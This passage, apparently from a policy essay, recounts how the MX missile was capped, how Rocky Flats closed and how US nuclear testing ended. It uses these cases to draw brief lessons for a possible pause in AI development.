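Laxalt and Utah's Orrin Hatch opposed the shelters but supported the missile. Utah also had a stake in the missile because Thiokol and Hercules, which were building two of its rocket stages, had large plants there. Reagan could satisfy both senators by cancelling the shelters without cancelling any missile work. The opponent who spoke to WGBH remembered that many campaigners had come to reject the missile itself on moral grounds. Those objections may have kept people going but did not defeat the missile, although he thought they had done the most to defeat it. Histories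 that say Reagan "axed the MX", such as the American Historical Association's, are describing the end of the shelters.

In November 1982 Reagan proposed basing 100 MX missiles close together near Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promoted the plan as needing little land. Congress rejected that plan too. After several more years of funding votes, only 50 missiles were deployed, in existing silos.

### A year on the railroad tracks

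Rocky Flats, about 16 miles northwest of Denver, began making plutonium parts for nuclear weapons in 1952. It was the only U.S. plant that made plutonium triggers, the cores that set off thermonuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, Rockwell, which built the B-1 bomber, ran the plant for the government.

The Rocky Flats plant had a bad safety record. In 1970 people around Denver learned that drums of plutonium waste had been leaking there since 1959 and that wind had spread contaminated soil, according to Boulder Magazine's *The Tumultuous Tale of Rocky Flats*. A five-day protest followed. The largest campaign began in April 1978, when about 3,500 people rallied at the plant and some stayed to sit on the railroad spur that served it.

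Protesters kept up the blockade on and off until April 1979, according to a participant's memoir published by Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship. Boulder Weekly's *Stirring the dust at Rocky Flats* (2013) puts the total number of arrests at about 500. At least 150 of those arrests came on one Sunday at the end, when about 300 trained protesters tried to block three entrances and found federal marshals waiting, as The Harvard Crimson's *Demonstrators Rally At Nuclear Facility* reported. Ten protesters received six months of unsupervised probation, and prosecutors stopped pursuing more than 100 others, according to newspaper entries indexed in the Denver Public Library's *Rocky Flats, Colorado. Protests and demonstrations*.

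Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers and was among those arrested, called the rail spur "a true seat of power" (quoted in The Colorado Independent's *Revisiting Rocky Flats*). Blocking supplies to the only plant of its kind could, in theory, hold up every new warhead, but the government had an equally strong reason to keep the plant open, and it had marshals to clear the tracks. Production continued for another ten years, despite a protest in October 1983 in which thousands of people joined hands along the perimeter to try to encircle the plant.

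The protests did make Rocky Flats famous. LeRoy Moore, who became one of the plant's most persistent critics, hadn't known there was a bomb plant outside Denver until he heard about the protesters on the railroad tracks. He was still campaigning over the contamination 35 years later.

### The raid of 1989

A federal investigation led to the shutdown of Rocky Flats, which the blockade had not achieved. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant over suspected environmental violations. The Energy Department suspended all nuclear work there and replaced Rockwell with another contractor, EG&G. *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003), a timeline of the site's history, notes that the sudden shutdown left large amounts of plutonium behind and that the plant never made weapons parts again.

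The raid led the government to suspend production so that it could deal with safety and environmental problems. The end of the Cold War then removed most of the need for new warheads, and with it most of the reason to fix those problems and start again. In January 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop producing new warheads for its submarine missiles, the main work still waiting for Rocky Flats, and the suspension became permanent.

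There is less reason to credit protest with closing Rocky Flats. Years of publicity may have made officials and the press more willing to believe bad news about the plant, but that falls well short of causing a raid. According to a later account from Voice Media Group, which publishes local newspapers, protesters in 1978 often talked more about nuclear war than about the pollution that led to the plant's closure. Investigators had the legal power to pursue a plant for mishandling waste, but not to shut one for making nuclear weapons.

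### Why a new site was easier to stop

At the MX site, most of the people who would have gained from the work hadn't arrived yet, while the ranchers, miners and Shoshone who stood to lose were already there, with their own organisations and members of Congress. An established plant like Rocky Flats already has workers who benefit from it. About 10,000 people worked there each day, and by Olson's reasoning they, and the shops and towns that depended on their wages, had far more reason to organise for the plant than most people in Denver had to organise against it.

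A new site also needs permissions that an old plant already has. The Air Force had to finish an environmental impact statement, apply for water and get control of federal land before it could start construction. Its schedule allowed ten months to get the land, which GAO said normally took about three years. The impact statement was already eight months late. Each delay hurt the Air Force much more than a years-long lawsuit hurts the operators of a plant that keeps running.

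The Air Force had almost no other sites for the MX shelters, whereas data center developers can often try another county. It had searched the continental United States and found seven suitable areas in ten states. It then ruled out land near coasts, borders and important military targets, which left only Nevada and Utah or a more populated, mostly private area of Texas and New Mexico, where people also objected.

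New weapons sites don't provoke local opposition just because they are new. The Minuteman missiles that the Air Force had earlier put under farm fields in South Dakota went largely unnoticed, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*. Those silos were small and scattered, and they didn't threaten to take over the region.

Rocky Flats is a poor test of how well a workforce can protect a plant. Protesters never came close to closing it, and the workers' jobs did not protect it from a criminal investigation. The shutdown also left a large staff guarding and cleaning up the plutonium, which gave the government some time to retrain people. Most of the land is now a wildlife refuge. The United States kept thousands of warheads containing triggers made at Rocky Flats, and Los Alamos later began making small numbers of new triggers.

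## The MX missile in Congress: how 200 planned missiles became 50

When Reagan gave up the desert shelters in 1981, most of the people who would have lived among them got what they wanted. National campaigners still wanted to stop the missile itself, and Congress still had to approve money for it every year. Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, joined the campaign in 1982. Its president, Fred Wertheimer, says in *MX Missile*, an interview with the Boston broadcaster GBH, that the group was interested in the MX partly because "it was a fight over money".

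The nuclear freeze had far more supporters than any campaign against a single missile, but the House could endorse a freeze without stopping any weapon. In GBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Norman Dicks, a Democrat from Washington State, describes how the House changed its freeze resolution so that new weapons could go ahead until the superpowers reached a verifiable agreement. Some members voted for both the freeze and the MX. Unlike the resolution, a cut to the missile's budget would take away the money to build it.

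### The same missile, year after year

Dozens of groups met weekly to plan the campaign. Wertheimer thought they went through seven or eight votes within two years. He had never seen another fight "where you lose but you make up a little ground" and keep coming back. Each defeat also showed the groups which members of Congress they might win over next time.

Congress sometimes added extra votes. In the fall of 1984 it postponed a decision on 21 missiles until the spring and required each chamber to approve the money twice, so Reagan had to win four votes in two weeks. Most of the tallies for the main votes on the missile come from Voteview's roll-call records, and the rest come from Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984) and the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Frees MX Funds, 55 to 45* and *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* (1985).

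| Date | Chamber and proposal | Yes–no | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 7, 1982 | House: delete $988 million for the missile | 245–176 | Passed | Voteview |
| May 24, 1983 | House: release money for the missile and its basing | 239–186 | Passed | Voteview |
| July 20, 1983 | House: strike production from the authorization bill | 207–220 | Failed | Voteview |
| Nov. 1, 1983 | House: strike $2.2 billion for production | 208–217 | Failed | Voteview |
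| May 16, 1984 | House: stop funding | 212–218 | Failed | Southern Changes |
| Mar. 19, 1985 | Senate: release $1.5 billion for 21 missiles | 55–45 | Passed | Los Angeles Times |
| Mar. 26, 1985 | House: the same | 219–213 | Passed | Voteview |
| Mar. 28, 1985 | House: the same, final approval | 217–210 | Passed | Los Angeles Times |
| May 23, 1985 | Senate: cap deployment at 50 | 78–20 | Passed | Voteview |
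| Oct. 30, 1985 | House: delete $1.7 billion for 12 missiles | 210–214 | Failed | Voteview |

Wertheimer's description fits the House votes. The missile's opponents had 186 votes in May 1983, 207 in July, 208 in November, 212 in May 1984 and, even after Reagan's landslide re-election, 213 in March 1985. But they did not regain their December 1982 majority in any of these votes.

### Why the House refused in 1982

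The 1982 vote surprised people partly because the missile had survived in committee days earlier. An amendment to cut its production money had failed there on a 26 to 26 tie after heavy White House lobbying, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan plan for MX wins a House committee vote*. On the House floor, 50 Republicans broke with Reagan. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* called the vote the first time in memory that either chamber had voted against a nuclear weapon. The House did not cut the missile's research money.

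An election had just given Democrats 26 more House seats, starting in January, and members took it as a message that voters wanted less military spending. The freeze movement changed some votes directly. Geraldine Ferraro, a New York Democrat who had twice supported MX funding, switched sides, explaining that she was "very much for the nuclear freeze".

Members of Congress were also voting on "dense pack", Reagan's plan to put the missiles close together in Wyoming. In theory, the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones arriving behind them, so some of the missiles would survive. Joseph Addabbo, the New York Democrat who led the opposition, said of the Air Force's briefings that the more officers explained the plan, "the less the members knew" (Time's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted*). The debate fell on the anniversary of Pearl Harbor, and opponents compared the missiles to the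 American planes lined up on the ground there.

Three days later, Reagan complained that members had misunderstood the vote, which was about money to produce the missile and not about where to put it (Reagan Library, 1982). Many members probably did understand, and voted against the money to reject the dense pack basing plan. The next May, after dense pack had been dropped, only 186 members voted against the missile, 59 fewer than in December, even though the new House had more Democrats. If the freeze and the elections had been the main reasons for the December result, the opposition should have grown.

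### The Scowcroft bargain

Between the two votes, a commission gave members a reason to support the missile. Reagan appointed it after Congress rejected dense pack, and chose as its chairman Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general who had been President Ford's national security adviser. In *Interview with Brent Scowcroft, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Scowcroft recalls that he first expected only to find "a decent burial for the MX". *The Politics of Saving the MX* (Opinion Archives) reports that the commission had to change the votes of at least 30 representatives to save the missile.

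Its April 1983 report recommended that the Air Force put 100 MX missiles in existing silos and develop a small mobile missile with a single warhead, soon known as Midgetman. It also recommended that the United States seek arms agreements that limited warheads instead of launchers, which would discourage both sides from building large missiles with many warheads.

Supporters of Midgetman argued that it would be a poor target. Dicks pointed out that the Soviets could destroy a ten-warhead missile in its silo with two of their own warheads, a gain of five to one. They would gain nothing by attacking a missile with one warhead, and they might not find it if it was mobile.

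Scowcroft says the package was also designed to win votes. Supporters of the MX and supporters of Midgetman would each accept the other missile to get their own. Others wanted neither missile but might support both if Reagan became serious about arms control.

But the plan put the MX back into silos that senators had already rejected as too easy to hit. At a hearing that April, Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, asked what had changed. Scowcroft reluctantly admitted that "political practicalities" had ruled out the safer ways of basing it, according to a study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2010).

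The bargain in the House depended on 40 to 50 moderates, by Dicks's count. They had enough votes to fund the missile or block it, and they asked for commitments on Midgetman and arms control in return for their support. Reagan replied in a letter to Dicks, which the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* printed in full. Barney Frank, a Massachusetts Democrat who opposed the missile, told GBH that the moderates had "suckered themselves". In his view, Congress could stop a president from doing something but couldn't make him negotiate seriously, so the moderates had traded their votes for a promise they couldn't enforce.

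Frank was right that the promise was weak. At the Geneva arms talks, the administration later proposed banning mobile missiles, which would have ruled out Midgetman, and the Air Force never deployed Midgetman. Dicks thought the bargain had helped bring Reagan to the arms agreements of the late 1980s. Frank credited Mikhail Gorbachev, who needed to cut Soviet military spending. Nicholas Mavroules, another Massachusetts Democrat, told GBH that the freeze movement had pushed Reagan toward arms control and that no member of Congress deserved credit for it.

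Dicks also remembered that the moderates' influence on the administration grew "as each vote became narrower and narrower." The moderates depended on the campaigners more than either group liked to admit, because Reagan would have had no reason to write to Dicks if Congress had been certain to fund the missile.

### Southern votes, contracts and bases

Southern Changes, a regional magazine, found that members from eleven Southern states cast 86 of the 218 votes for the missile in May 1984. Of the 72 Democrats who supported it, 51 were Southerners. The magazine particularly blamed six Southern Democrats who had voted against the missile the previous November but for it in May. If those six had voted against it again, its opponents would have won by 218 to 212.

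The magazine's own list of votes shows that five other Southerners (four Democrats and a Republican) switched in the opposite direction between the same two votes, which makes the six switches look less decisive. The South's steady support for the missile mattered much more than those six switches.

Contracts don't obviously explain Southern members' support for the MX. The silos were in Wyoming and Nebraska, and the big rocket plants were in Utah. The magazine didn't look at subcontracts, so it can't rule them out as an explanation. But Southern members had a reputation for supporting the military generally, which would produce the same pattern even without any MX work at home.

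Members from places with a stake in the missile didn't all behave alike either. Mavroules led the effort to limit it, although some of his constituents worked on it in plants next to his district. Senator Alan Simpson of Wyoming, whose bishop supported the freeze, said part of him deeply wanted to reduce arms, but he planned to vote for the money.

The House voted on the B-1 bomber in the same months as the MX, and fewer members voted against the bomber. In November 1983 an amendment to cancel its production money got 175 votes, 33 fewer than the amendment against the MX. In May 1984 the gap was 49 votes. The bomber's contracts in 48 states probably explain some of the gap, and according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's study, jobs won it Democratic support. Many members also considered bombers less dangerous than missiles because bombers were too slow for a surprise attack.

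### The bargaining chip

Reagan warned in December 1982 that refusing the MX could "handcuff our negotiators" (Reagan Library, 1982). The argument worked best in March 1985, when he timed the votes on 21 more missiles to coincide with the opening of new arms talks in Geneva. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Negotiator Lobbies for MX* reported that he told House members their vote could mean "the difference between success and defeat" in the talks. He also brought his chief negotiator, Max Kampelman, back from Geneva to meet wavering members. The House speaker, Tip O'Neill, who opposed the missile, thought Kampelman had persuaded half a dozen Democrats and decided the result.

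Senator Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, doubted that another hundred missiles would frighten the Soviets, since their last proposal would have let the United States deploy 680 of that size. Mavroules complained that the United States had never offered to trade the MX away.

Many of the senators who voted to fund the MX didn't believe in it. Some didn't want to undercut the negotiators, and some Democrats admitted privately that they were afraid of looking weak on defense. Republican sources said the White House had told the party's undecided senators that Reagan wouldn't campaign for them if they voted no. These votes were hard to keep, and many of these senators already wanted to phase out the missile the following year.

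### From stopping the missile to capping it

Les AuCoin, an Oregon Democrat, had warned in May 1983 that Congress had never "permanently cancelled" a strategic weapon once it had passed this stage of funding. The word "permanently" was necessary because Carter had cancelled the B-1 and Reagan had brought it back. AuCoin was right about the first missiles. Michael Mawby of the disarmament group SANE told GBH that after losing the vote on the first 21, he and other campaigners asked their allies in Congress to take the money back, and the allies "looked at us like we were crazy".

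The campaigners decided to limit the number of missiles instead. They argued that 50 would be too few to threaten the Soviets with a first strike. Dicks made the same case, pointing out that 50 missiles carried 500 warheads, enough to attack about 250 Soviet launchers, far fewer than the Soviets had. Frank thought there was no military reason for 50 and called it "purely a political compromise".

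In the House, Mavroules proposed a permanent limit of 40 missiles and had the votes to pass it. In the Senate, Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with great influence on military questions, proposed a limit of 50 for one year. Nunn had voted for the 21 missiles in March. His version passed 78 to 20, and negotiators from the two chambers then agreed on a permanent limit of 50. The Air Force could deploy more only if Congress approved a base more likely to survive an attack.

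The Senate was less hostile to the missile than the lopsided vote suggests. Pentagon officials called the result a victory because they had feared a limit of 40, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?*. But they still wanted 100 missiles, and hardly anyone in Congress expected them to get more than 50.

The federal deficit had also become a bigger obstacle to funding the missile. An Air Force officer told the newspaper that voters now cared more about the deficit than about new missiles, and that even the Pentagon's usual supporters in Congress felt pressure over it. Frank tried to use this pressure in October, when he moved to delete the money for 12 more missiles. He told members they could cut $1.7 billion without anyone accusing them of harming national security.

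The House passed his amendment, but the administration lobbied members hard and won a second vote a few hours later, 214 to 210. Three members had changed sides and three other opponents of the missile didn't vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*. One who changed sides was Claude Pepper of Florida, who had also been among the six Southerners who switched in 1984. Bill Chappell, another Florida Democrat, argued that the amendment would halt the deployment of about 40 missiles that Congress had already paid for. Money already spent had become a reason to spend more, as AuCoin had warned.

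### Who cut the force?

Wertheimer considered the cap of 50 a historic victory, the first time Congress had denied a president the nuclear weapon he wanted. Frank, who had fought on the same side, called it "about a 50-50 split". Zwart (2012) attributes the outcome to rivalry between the military services, competition for money, arms control and changes in nuclear strategy, as well as the fight in Congress.

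The campaigners can't claim credit for the whole reduction from 200 missiles to 50. Reagan himself lowered the number to 100, though he hoped Congress would accept a smaller force. The funding votes in Congress then cut it to 50.

The number fell partly because the missile had no safe base. Representative Les Aspin, who helped to save it in 1983, called it "the homeless waif of weapons" and counted 34 proposed ways to base it. Moderates like Nunn would have had much less reason to impose a limit if a safe base had existed. But the basing problem was partly political. Scowcroft and Dicks both thought Congress would have kept funding Carter's desert shelters if Reagan hadn't abandoned them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The ICBM Problem Rolls On*, Aspin says the difficulty had always been finding a solution that enough lawmakers could accept. The ranchers, Shoshone and Mormons who opposed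 the shelters had therefore helped the campaigners in Washington, whether or not they opposed the missile itself.

In 1986 the Pentagon tried to solve the problem behind the limit, the vulnerability of silos, by proposing to keep the missiles on trains that would scatter across the country's railroads in a crisis. Congress still didn't approve the extra 50 missiles, and in 1990 it barred the Air Force from deploying the missile on trains at all. By then the Cold War was ending and money was short, so the refusal is weak evidence of the campaigners' strength. In 1985, though, the missile's flaws alone probably wouldn't have produced a limit, because Congress had known about them in 1983 and voted for the missile anyway. The campaigners kept the votes close and brought the question back until the moderates had no reasons left to buy more.

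Congress could limit the MX program because the government was the only buyer, as it was for the B-1. If three more members had changed sides in October 1985, the House would have voted to stop production of 12 missiles, and the contractors couldn't have sold them to anyone else. Opponents of nuclear testing also used Congress's control over spending in 1992.

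## The weapons laboratories and the nuclear test ban

A ban on nuclear tests would have hurt Boeing or Rockwell very little, because aircraft and missile companies can build new bombers and missiles to carry warheads that already work. Warhead designers had much more to lose, because the surest way to show that a new warhead works is to explode it.

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, engineers most of the other parts. The Energy Department and its predecessors have always paid for all three. During the Cold War the University of California managed the two design laboratories for the government. Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos from 1970 to 1979, said in an interview by Mulkin in *The View from San Diego* that a national laboratory was "part of the family" in Washington, and that the laboratories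 got their land and buildings free and could move money from one project to another.

The three laboratories' influence came from knowing things about nuclear weapons that hardly anyone else knew, many of them secret. They were too few to build a coalition like the B-1's 5,200 companies, but they had a powerful ally in the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr 2010), an introduction to declassified papers on the subject, reports that the laboratories and the Joint Chiefs both saw testing as a way to keep up with the Soviet Union or stay ahead of it.

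### Clean bombs and hidden tests

Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, founded Livermore with the physicist Ernest Lawrence in 1952 and directed it from 1958 to 1960. By mid-1957, fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere had frightened people in many countries, and President Eisenhower was considering a test ban. On June 24, Lawrence and Teller met him for 40 minutes and argued that more tests would let them develop "clean" bombs, with little fallout. Two days later, Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" at a news conference.

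Eisenhower had also suggested sharing the clean bomb with "the other fellow", meaning the Soviets. Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this would be a bad idea, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. Sharing it would have reduced the fallout from Soviet bombs too, so fallout probably wasn't Teller's main concern.

Teller also argued that the Soviets would cheat. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, and the pause lasted until the Soviets resumed in 1961. During the pause, American physicists calculated that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would shake the ground far less than the same bomb packed tightly in rock, an effect called decoupling. If it worked, seismologists might mistake a sizable test for a small earthquake, or miss it. Teller and other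 opponents of a ban emphasized this possibility.

The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, so the treaty they signed in 1963 covered only tests in the air, in space and underwater. Edward Teller told the Senate that even this was a mistake, but senators approved the treaty by 80 to 19. The laboratories could still test underground, and to win over the Joint Chiefs, President Kennedy promised a vigorous program of underground tests and strong support for the laboratories. About two-thirds of all American nuclear tests came after the treaty. These later tests attracted much less protest because the treaty had removed most of the fallout.

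Teller was only partly responsible for the gap in the treaty. The Soviets disliked foreign inspectors, and verifying a ban would have been hard even without decoupling. But the theory helped opponents argue that no practical number of inspections would be enough.

### How Carter's test ban shrank

Four days after taking office in January 1977, Jimmy Carter called for an immediate end to all nuclear explosions. According to *Comprehensive Contradiction* (Leonard, 2012), a thesis that draws on declassified papers, American, Soviet and British negotiators had agreed on 90 to 95 percent of a permanent ban by the end of that year. Carter then had to negotiate over the ban with officials in his own government.

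At a White House meeting in May 1978, General David Jones of the Joint Chiefs said that a test ban was not in the country's interest, because he worried about Soviet cheating and because the laboratory directors had said they couldn't keep enough confidence in the weapons without testing them. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, a former director of Livermore, pointed out that announcing a plan to resume tests would make it easier to keep laboratory staff. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* meeting, everyone agreed that even tests equal to a few pounds or tons of explosive would be "useful for maintaining the laboratories".

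Later that month Carter reduced the permanent ban to five years. His State Department and arms control advisers had recommended this to win over the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department, but it didn't work. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger argued in June that if Carter wouldn't allow tests in the kiloton range (a thousand tons of explosive or more), the laboratories' ability to keep their skills would depend on whether the ban lasted three years or five. In July Carter settled on three years. In August Donald Kerr, the Energy Department official in charge of weapons and later director of Los Alamos, told Congress that his department would support even a three-year ban only if testing automatically resumed afterwards.

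Agnew thought he had stopped the ban himself. He told Mulkin that Schlesinger had arranged for him and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, to meet with Carter for almost two hours, and that the two of them "turned Carter around". As proof, he cited the many enemies they had made on the other side.

Carter's papers suggest that the laboratory directors had a more limited influence. Their opinion was already affecting the debate in May, through General Jones, and it helped turn a permanent ban into a short one. But Carter never agreed to allow kiloton tests, which the Energy Department wanted most. He also had a reason for delay that had little to do with the laboratories. His political advisers warned in July that sending the Senate a test ban could hurt the SALT II arms treaty, and he decided that SALT II mattered more and should go first. The Senate never approved SALT II, and after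 the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan there was no chance for a test ban either.

Kincade noted in *Banning nuclear tests* that the argument against a test ban had moved from the difficulty of detecting Soviet cheating to the need to keep American weapons reliable. The change suited the laboratories because few people outside them could contradict a director who said that a warhead might stop working, whereas many university seismologists could judge whether the United States would detect a Soviet test.

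Some people challenged the laboratories' case for testing. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked Carter why the laboratories hadn't routinely tested weapons from the stockpile if reliability tests were so important, and pointed out that no certified weapon had ever failed to explode. Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor at Los Alamos, no longer had a budget to defend, and he joined two other weapons experts in writing to Carter that the stockpile could stay reliable without nuclear tests. Bradbury had run the laboratory for a quarter of a century, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

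### The supercollider rider of 1992

By 1992 the Soviet Union was gone and Russia and France had stopped testing, but President George H. W. Bush wanted to continue U.S. tests. His administration said it needed at least six a year, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that giving them up would be irresponsible (Los Angeles Times, *House Joins Ban on Nuclear Tests; Collider Funds May Prevent Veto*).

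Congress put the moratorium in the annual energy and water spending bill, which also pays for the weapons laboratories. Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, sponsored the Senate amendment with two Democrats, Jim Exon and George Mitchell. LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban*, an environmental group's guide to the vote, gives the terms:

- no tests for nine months;
- then up to 15 tests over three and a quarter years, only to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons;
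- no tests at all after September 30, 1996, unless the former Soviet republics tested after that date (the final law extended the exception to any foreign country).

The Senate adopted the amendment by 68 to 26 on August 3. Seventeen Republicans voted for it, and the majority was large enough to override a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. The White House had said Bush would veto the bill if it contained the moratorium.

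But the bill also contained $517 million for the Superconducting Super Collider, an $8 billion particle collider under construction in Texas. Bush needed Texas in the November election, and a president can't veto one part of a bill and sign the rest. He signed it on October 2 and welcomed the collider's funding in his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992). The Independent reported that the moratorium also applied to Britain, because Britain carried out its tests in Nevada.

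In the fights over the B-1 and the MX, local jobs had mostly helped the weapons' supporters. This time, opponents of testing used Texas's interest in the collider to overcome resistance from the laboratories and the Pentagon. Congress cancelled the collider a year later, but the United States has not resumed nuclear test explosions.

### Paying the laboratories not to test

President Clinton inherited the right to carry out the 15 tests, and his National Security Council staff worked with the laboratories and the Pentagon on a plan to conduct all of them. But the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, delayed the decision until she understood it better. *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (von Hippel, 1995) explains how an outsider then joined the discussion.

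Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, had just written a paper arguing that the country needed no more tests. Daniel Ellsberg, whom police had arrested at Rocky Flats in the 1970s, sent it to senior officials. O'Leary's staff gave von Hippel a temporary security clearance and invited him to argue against the tests in two secret sessions in May 1993. He thought the case for testing was extremely weak, because nobody could name a problem that the tests would fix. One purely political argument was that the Senate might reject a permanent ban if the laboratories, after insisting on reliability tests for so long, hadn't done any.

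O'Leary decided against testing, and Clinton extended the moratorium. According to von Hippel, the laboratories received in exchange a new program to preserve their skills and funding. It became known as Stockpile Stewardship.

Under Stockpile Stewardship, the laboratories maintain existing warheads without exploding them. *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis, 1999) reports that Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, compared the work to a medical checkup. Technicians take weapons apart and look for corrosion, cracks and other changes. If they find a change, scientists compare it with data from about 1,000 past nuclear tests, do laboratory experiments and run computer simulations to determine whether it would affect the explosion. Other experts then check their conclusion. The laboratories can repair the part, replace it or monitor it. Each year their directors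 advise the government on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable.

Stewardship needed equipment that physicists were glad to have, including some of the world's fastest computers and a giant laser at Livermore, the National Ignition Facility. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told senators in 1999 that the government had spent $28 billion on stewardship since 1992, about $4 billion a year. The Clinton administration promised $45 billion over the following ten years. In fiscal 2025 Congress provided about $19 billion for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work. That is roughly double the promised annual amount after inflation, although much of it goes to rebuilding factories and making new warhead parts.

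### What the directors told the Senate in 1999

In 1996 Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. He needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. Republican leaders kept it in committee for two years. In September 1999 Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, threatened to hold up the Senate's business until he got a vote. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, surprised the treaty's supporters by offering a vote within two weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

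The three laboratory directors testified on October 7, and their answers are in the Congressional Record (1999). Senator Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, asked whether they would rely on stewardship instead of nuclear tests, assuming a safeguard that let the president leave the treaty if an essential weapon needed testing.

John Browne of Los Alamos said yes, if the government provided "sustained resources" and kept the safeguard. Tarter also said yes, but told Levin that judging the treaty was the Senate's job. Paul Robinson of Sandia said he would accept stewardship as a substitute. John Warner, the committee's chairman, asked when the program would be good enough. Browne and Tarter thought it would be in its best position between 2005 and 2010, and Robinson guessed 10 to 20 years.

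The next day senators argued over what the directors had meant. Joseph Biden, a Democrat who supported the treaty, read from page 59 of the transcript, where the directors said yes. Warner, a Republican who opposed it, read from page 50, where they gave their dates. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, said they had "maneuvered around a bit" and reminded the Senate that they worked for the president. In a joint statement that day, the directors said that there could never be a guarantee, but that they were confident a "fully supported and sustained" program could maintain the weapons without nuclear tests.

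The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. The testimony probably didn't decide the result. Clinton had already admitted he didn't have the votes, and Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had offered to postpone the vote if Clinton promised in writing not to seek approval again during his presidency. But the directors' doubts gave Republicans a respectable reason to vote no. Six former defense secretaries also opposed the treaty, and most senators couldn't judge the physics themselves.

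### Were the laboratories bought off?

In 1978 the laboratory directors said they couldn't keep enough confidence in the weapons without tests, but in 1999 their successors said they could if funding continued. Biden, who was on their side, thought their remaining doubts were mainly about whether Congress would provide the $45 billion and keep the safeguard. This could suggest that the government had bought their agreement.

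The laboratories had asked for all 15 tests and lost the fight over testing in 1992 and 1993, before stewardship existed, so the timing doesn't fit a simple bribe. The money gave them a reason to live with a decision they had opposed, but they still voiced doubts when Warner questioned them. Robinson was the most doubtful of the three directors, although his laboratory, Sandia, doesn't design the nuclear explosives and had less reason than the others to want to test them.

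The directors also had new evidence by 1999. Siegfried Hecker, Browne's predecessor, wrote in 1997 that since testing stopped, the laboratories had found several problems that they would once have investigated with a nuclear test. They had used calculations, experiments and old test data instead, and were confident enough in the results to certify the weapons. This supports both sides a little, because tests would have been useful but the scientists managed without them.

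Helms gave the strongest technical case for testing. He said that a third of the designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems, and that in three-quarters of those cases only a test had revealed the problem. Two warheads that the laboratories tried to rebuild, the W52 and W68, had exploded with much less force than their designers predicted. Helms's evidence is consistent with Vance's statement that no certified weapon had failed to explode. A warhead that explodes too weakly may fail to destroy a missile silo but would still destroy much of a city. The reliability the country needed therefore depended on what it wanted the weapons to do, and physicists have no special authority on that question.

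The laboratories had serious technical arguments against a test ban, and they also had an interest in making them. This interest was clearest in the 1978 meetings, when officials valued small tests partly because they would keep the laboratories' staff together. But the staff's skills also helped keep the weapons reliable, so even an honest director couldn't completely separate the laboratory's needs from the country's.

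The laboratories were more persuasive because they appeared to have nothing to gain. "Everyone knows you have nothing personal to gain, so you have good credibility," Agnew said of the national laboratories. After he left to run a company that built nuclear reactors, he found people in Washington more suspicious of him because he now had something to sell. Scientists at AI companies have similar control over expert knowledge, but many of them own shares, so their position is more like Agnew's at the reactor company than at the laboratory.

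The laboratories were also cheap to compensate. They had fought a test ban harder than any other institution, and the promise of $4.5 billion a year made it acceptable to them. Even adjusted for inflation, that is only about 1 percent of what five large technology companies are spending on capital projects in 2026, so a government that wanted to compensate AI companies for a pause would need far more money. It could still pay a smaller group within the industry, such as researchers who might work on safety.

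### Pressure to resume testing

The Senate has not voted on the treaty again, and India and Pakistan's tests in 1998 triggered the 1992 law's exception. The United States has therefore refrained from nuclear explosions mainly by policy, which a president can change. In October 2025 Donald Trump told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department runs nuclear tests. Because Trump addressed a different department, the order probably didn't come from the laboratories. The vice president and the defense secretary made statements about the order but didn't make clear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or test flights of missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

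*Experts* (Losey, 2025) cites experts who say that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too, which would give them a chance to catch up. The laboratories' data from past tests gives the United States an advantage under a moratorium, so the laboratories may be less eager for new tests than they were in 1978.

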